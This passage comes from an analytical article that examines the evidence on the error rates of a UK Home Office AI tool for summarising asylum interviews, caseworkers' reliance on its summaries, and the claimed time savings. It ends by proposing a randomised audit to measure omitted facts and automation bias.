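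If the experts picked the 203 summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval for the first-stage failure rate is about 17% to 28%. The interval for the second-review failure rate, based on 30 failed summaries, is about 11% to 20%. But the Home Office hasn't explained how the experts chose the summaries. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", a loose term for looking at a few files, which could mean choosing them at random or taking whichever were easiest to find. The true first-stage failure rate could be well below 22% if the experts concentrated on summaries that looked doubtful, or above it if they preferred short, simple interviews.

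#### An estimated total

Open Rights Group also states that the experts checked just 0.3% of "total generated summaries". The Home Office has not disclosed that total. Illingworth shows how to get the percentage from another figure, the average of 17,515 asylum cases that the department handles each month:

203 / (4 × 17,515) = 0.29%

The result is the share of estimated cases that experts checked, not the share of summaries. Some cases may not have involved a summary, and the tool operated for only about three of the four months. Based on three months of cases, the share would be 0.4%. If ACS had produced only 10,000 summaries, experts would have checked 2% of them.

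The percentage of summaries checked matters less than critics imply, because the precision of a random sample hardly depends on the total number of summaries. Checking a larger share would not have fixed the problem of an unexplained sample. The small share matters more to individual claimants, because experts could correct very few of the summaries that caseworkers used, whatever the true total.

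#### Seven reports

According to Illingworth, the fault-reporting inbox received seven reports in four months. At a 17% failure rate, even 10,000 ACS summaries would have included 1,700 failures.

Like other complaint counts, this one misses errors that nobody notices. A caseworker who spots a mistake can also take the right fact from the transcript and carry on without reporting it. The seven reports are therefore almost useless for estimating how many summaries are wrong.

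### Is the tool getting worse?

Open Rights Group describes both the 22% and the 15% as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap between 9% and 22%, but the two checks differed in several ways.

| | Pilot | Checks after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Technical specialists | Subject-matter experts |
| Summaries | All of them | 203, with no published method of selection |
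| Caseworkers | Two offices | All asylum caseworkers |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for consistency |

The change in standard could have pushed the failure rate in either direction. A badly organised summary with no factual errors might have passed in the pilot and failed in 2026, and the reverse might have happened to a summary with information missing. The model or its instructions may also have changed, and the Home Office has refused to publish the instructions.

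So the figures don't prove that the tool has become less accurate, but they do make the 9% a poor guide to its current performance. Norris, the minister then responsible, gave that figure in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to an MP who had asked Parliament about error rates. He replied a week before the launch, when he had no live results to give. To find out how much of the increase comes from the new standard, the department could have its experts mark some of the 2024 summaries using the current form.

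### Missing facts that don't count as a failure

The experts' form has five criteria. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, which means factual agreement with the transcript. Experts also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot by itself fail a summary.

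An omission might still cause a failure indirectly, if an expert decides that a summary without the central fact doesn't help them understand the case. But experts may disagree about this, and an otherwise clear summary could easily seem useful.

A summary could pass the check and still omit the best evidence that an applicant is in danger. For example, a woman might tell her interviewer that police came to her sister's house last month and asked where she was. If the summary correctly covered her political activity, her arrest and her journey to Britain but left out the police visit, it would still score well for consistency, because every sentence would agree with the transcript. It would also give a caseworker a good idea of the case.

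Caseworkers would also find this kind of error hard to notice. In the pilot, the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office said it might reconsider. References would let a caseworker verify the woman's arrest quickly, but the summary omits the police visit, so the caseworker would have to read page 31 of the transcript to find it.

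The department should publish the relevance scores it already holds. If nearly all 203 scores were high, much of this concern would disappear. If many of the 139 passes had low scores, the share of summaries that could mislead a caseworker would be higher than the 22% failure rate.

### Where do the 23 minutes come from?

The official answer to these concerns is that caseworkers don't rely on the summary. The day after the launch, Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. He added that quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted to support the claim.

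Critics doubt that this protects claimants. In Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove argues that a human decision is still risky if it rests on an inaccurate summary. Alsherif and Deen write in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers don't have to check the tool's output against the original material. The minister and his critics could both be right, because a caseworker can read the transcript and the summary without comparing them line by line.

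The time saving makes the minister's answer harder to accept. Norris had cited it in March as a merit of the tool, and it comes from caseworkers spending less time reviewing transcripts. Illingworth concludes that the saving exists "to the extent that the summary replaces the record". This is a reasonable suspicion, but caseworkers could save time in several ways.

| How the caseworker saves time | Does she still read the whole transcript? |
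|---|---|
| She refreshes her memory from the summary instead of rereading the transcript | Yes, once |
| She uses the summary instead of writing her own notes | Yes |
| She skims the transcript because the summary has told her the story | Not carefully |
| She skips pages that the summary suggests are unimportant | No |

The pilot partly supports the first explanation. The Home Office designed ACS partly to help caseworkers get back into a case, and users described the summary as a refresher. The second explanation would also fit the minister's answer, although Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that officers order their thoughts by writing summaries themselves. If so, a caseworker who didn't write the summary could read every page and still understand the case less well.

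Some caseworkers in the pilot reported saving hardly any time because the summaries had no references to the transcript. They may have been the ones who checked the summaries against the transcript. If careful checking takes up most of the time saved, the 23-minute saving came mainly from caseworkers who checked less.

The average times don't settle the question. A caseworker who spends 49 minutes on a 50-page transcript has almost a minute per page, which is enough to read it quickly. The Home Office also interviewed 11 caseworkers, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people may not notice their own automation bias, and caseworkers wouldn't know if they had missed a fact that the summary left out.

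National figures are also weak evidence of the tool's effect. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly average of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, the mix of cases and other policies could explain both changes. But given these figures, ministers can't cite faster decisions overall as proof that the tool works.

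### An audit that would settle the dispute

At the end of October 2026, the chief inspector of borders and immigration was considering whether to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information, and that the Home Office had committed to publishing updated evaluations. The main questions are how often summaries omit or distort important facts, and whether caseworkers notice. An audit needs to measure both, because another user survey or another estimate of time saved would not answer them.

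The first part would be a random sample, with experts who decide what matters before they see the summary:

1. The Home Office publishes the number of summaries that ACS has produced since its launch, and the auditors draw 450 at random from the full list.
2. Two people who know asylum law read each transcript separately and list the facts that could affect the claim. One of them comes from outside the department, because colleagues with the same training may overlook the same facts.
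3. They compare their lists with each other and with the summary. A third expert settles disagreements, and the auditors report how many there were.
4. A summary fails if it gets an important fact wrong or leaves one out. The auditors report the two kinds of failure separately.

If 5% of summaries omitted something important, a sample of 450 would measure that rate to within about two percentage points. At 72 minutes per transcript, the reading would take about 1,080 hours. If ACS does save 23 minutes per case, it would recover those hours in fewer than 3,000 cases.

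The second part would test the minister's claim that reading the evidence protects claimants. Auditors couldn't ethically leave known errors in the summaries of live claims, so they would use 100 closed cases in which the summary omits an important fact. If the sample contained too few such cases, they could delete a fact from accurate summaries. For each case, two caseworkers would each write a practice decision. Both would have the full transcript, and one, chosen at random, would also have the flawed summary. Neither would be told that the summary omits a fact.

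The auditors would then count how many decisions failed to deal with that fact. This is a much more sensitive measure than the general quality of the decision, which depends on many things besides the summary. Suppose caseworkers with the summary overlook the fact in 30 cases and those without it in 12. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11, so the summary probably caused some of the oversights. (Caseworkers who know they are taking part in an exercise may read more carefully than usual, so the real effect could be larger.)

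If both groups overlooked about the same number of facts, that would be good evidence for the minister's position, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. If caseworkers with summaries overlooked many more, the rule that they must read everything would not be enough of a safeguard, and the Home Office would have to fix the summaries or stop using them.
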